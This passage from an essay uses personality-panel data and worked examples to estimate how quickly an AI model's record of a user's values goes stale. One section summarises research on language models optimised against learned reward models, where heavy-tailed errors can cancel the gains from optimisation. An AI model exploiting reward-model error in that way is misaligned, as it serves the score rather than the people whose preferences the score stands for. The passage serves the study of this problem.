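Only the music row in the table directly measures how well an unchanged model performs. It also shows one of the fastest declines, though new songs account for part of it. Even so, an assistant that recommends music will need new information long before one that weighs security against achievement does.

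### From differences between people to one person's choices

Most of the correlations in the table compare people with each other, but the formula for the share of the gain needs a correlation across the options facing one person. The two kinds of correlation can be compared using Wright and Jackson's *Are Some People More Consistent?* (2022). They used personality data on 21,616 people in four national panels, from Germany, Australia, the United States and the Netherlands. For each person, they correlated the answers to all the personality items in one wave with that person's answers in another.

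Between the first two waves, these profile correlations averaged 0.59 to 0.69. Pairing each person's first profile with a stranger's second one still gave averages of 0.27 to 0.40, because some items tend to get more agreement than others.

The German panel allows a direct comparison because Schimmack used the same survey to estimate stability across people. Wright and Jackson's fitted curve falls from 0.58 for waves four years apart to about 0.554 for waves twelve years apart. Subtracting the 0.27 that strangers share gives 0.31 and 0.284, so people kept about 92% of what was personal in their profiles over the extra eight years. The estimates across people imply 89% for the same eight years. Rounding in the published curve could move the 92% by a percentage point or two, so the two methods agree about as closely as could be expected. For the average person, at least, stability across people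 seems to be a reasonable stand-in for the stability of a person's own profile.

It leaves out the ordering that people share, however, and the assistant's choices benefit from that too. About half of the variance in a true Dutch value profile came from preferences that nearly everyone has, such as putting benevolence above power. If those don't change, the correlation for one person's whole profile is

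r = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.983ᵗ

which stays above 0.9 for 13 years instead of 6, and above 0.8 for about 30 instead of 13. Which times apply depends on the choices that the assistant faces. If it has to choose between helping Ruth's mother and impressing Ruth's neighbours, the shared half does most of the work. If sensible people would disagree about the options, only the personal half helps, and the shorter times apply.

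The longer times also count the shared half toward the old record's accuracy, although an assistant could have learned that half from the average Dutch person's values without asking Ruth anything.

### Fast changers behind an average

In the panel imagined in the previous section, four-fifths of people had a stability of 0.93 over eleven years and the other fifth had 0.43, for an average of 0.83. For the majority, r would stay above 0.9 for about 16 years. For the rest, it would fall below 0.9 in less than a year and a half. Using the average would give an estimate of six years, which is wrong for both groups.

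The real Dutch data seem to show something similar, since a quarter of the panel had a profile stability below 0.47 and another quarter had one above 0.84. But each of those correlations is based on only nine values, so chance affects them a lot. If everybody's profile had the same underlying correlation of 0.70, chance alone would put the quartiles at roughly 0.53 and 0.82. The spread Leijen and colleagues report is only a little wider.

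Better evidence comes from following the same people through several waves, because chance is unlikely to produce large changes in the same person repeatedly. Wright and Jackson used panels with four to nine waves of data and found that people who changed a lot between one pair of waves also tended to change a lot between the next. Their model separates lasting differences between people from fluctuations between waves, and estimates the standard deviation of people's starting consistency at 0.15 to 0.19. In the Dutch panel, with an average of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 0.15, about one person in six would start below 0.49.

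They conclude that inconsistency is a lasting personal trait, and that neither life events nor measurement error explains it well. Their argument against measurement error is the weaker of the two. Someone who always rushes through questionnaires will look inconsistent in every wave even if their values don't change. Someone who gives nearly every item the same rating will too, because tiny differences then determine the shape of the whole profile.

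The cause may not matter much for Ruth's assistant, since old answers are a poor guide whether the person is careless or changeable. Some warning signs are easy to observe. In the three panels that included people aged 30 or under, profile correlations were 0.05 to 0.11 lower for that group. Correlations were 0.04 to 0.06 higher among people with a degree. People high in neuroticism were less consistent than average, and agreeable and conscientious people were more consistent. But the assistant would learn more from a second set of Ruth's answers than from any of these signs.

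Some people also moved back towards their starting point, so no single decay rate can describe them. In the German panel, about 30% had profiles that resembled their first one more closely as the interval grew, and in the Dutch panel about 9% did.

### Extreme options

If the values are jointly normal, the assistant keeps the same share of the gain whether it chooses among ten options or ten thousand. This depends on the errors in the old values having thin tails, so that very large errors are extremely rare.

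Suppose Ruth's old and new values agree perfectly, except that the old value is ten standard deviations too high for one option in a thousand. Perhaps she was once passionate about these few things and now feels nothing special for them. The correlation between old and new values is 0.95. If the assistant chooses among ten options, they will almost never include an exception, and it keeps 99% of the gain. If it chooses among a thousand, there is a 63% chance that they include at least one exception, and whenever they do, the assistant will choose one. Averaged over all searches of a thousand options, it keeps only 42% of the gain, although the correlation is still 0.95.

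Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a more general version. They study language models trained to score highly on a learned model of human ratings, and they write the score as the true value plus an error. One theorem covers a system that accepts only options scoring above a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed, so that extreme ones are not very rare, and the true values have much thinner tails, raising the threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the accepted options back to that of an average option. If the errors are thin-tailed enough and independent of the true values, and the true values have no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps increasing the expected true value.

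Kwa and colleagues also examined two reward models and found scores that looked mostly thin-tailed, which suggests thin-tailed errors. But they think errors and true values are probably not independent in practice. It is unclear whether preference change has thin or heavy tails, and the panels can't show which, because a rating scale that stops at 7 can't record a change of ten standard deviations. Most people do seem to drop a few passions completely, though, and an assistant that searches thousands of jobs or houses is more likely than a friend who knows of five to find an option that matches a dropped passion.

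### A disastrous choice at r = 0.9

The share of the gain also treats the harm from every mistake as proportional to the ratings. Suppose Ruth's assistant keeps a record of her wishes about medical treatment. At thirty-one, she rated ten situations from −5 (certainly don't treat me) to +5 (certainly treat me), using each whole number except 0 once. Ten years later, nine of her ratings are the same, but her rating for being put on a ventilator for an illness that would leave her in a wheelchair has gone from −2 to +3.

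The old ratings have a mean of 0 and their squares add up to 110. The new ones have a mean of 0.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 112.5. The products of the old and new ratings add up to 100, so

r = 100 ÷ √(110 × 112.5) = 0.90

The old form still does well when decisions are weighted by the ratings. If each right decision adds the rated strength of the wish behind it and each wrong one subtracts it, following the old form scores 25 out of a possible 31 points, or 81%.

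Then Ruth catches that illness and arrives at the hospital unconscious. The assistant passes on her old instruction, the doctors withhold the ventilator, and she dies of an illness she wanted to survive. The correlation averages over all ten situations, but Ruth faces only one. A higher limit such as 0.95 would have ruled out this form, but a form covering forty situations could contain the same reversal and still pass.

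The old rating was a hint that her preference might reverse, since a mild −2 needs to change less than a −5 to switch sign. An assistant that knew a wrong answer could kill her had ten years to ask her again.
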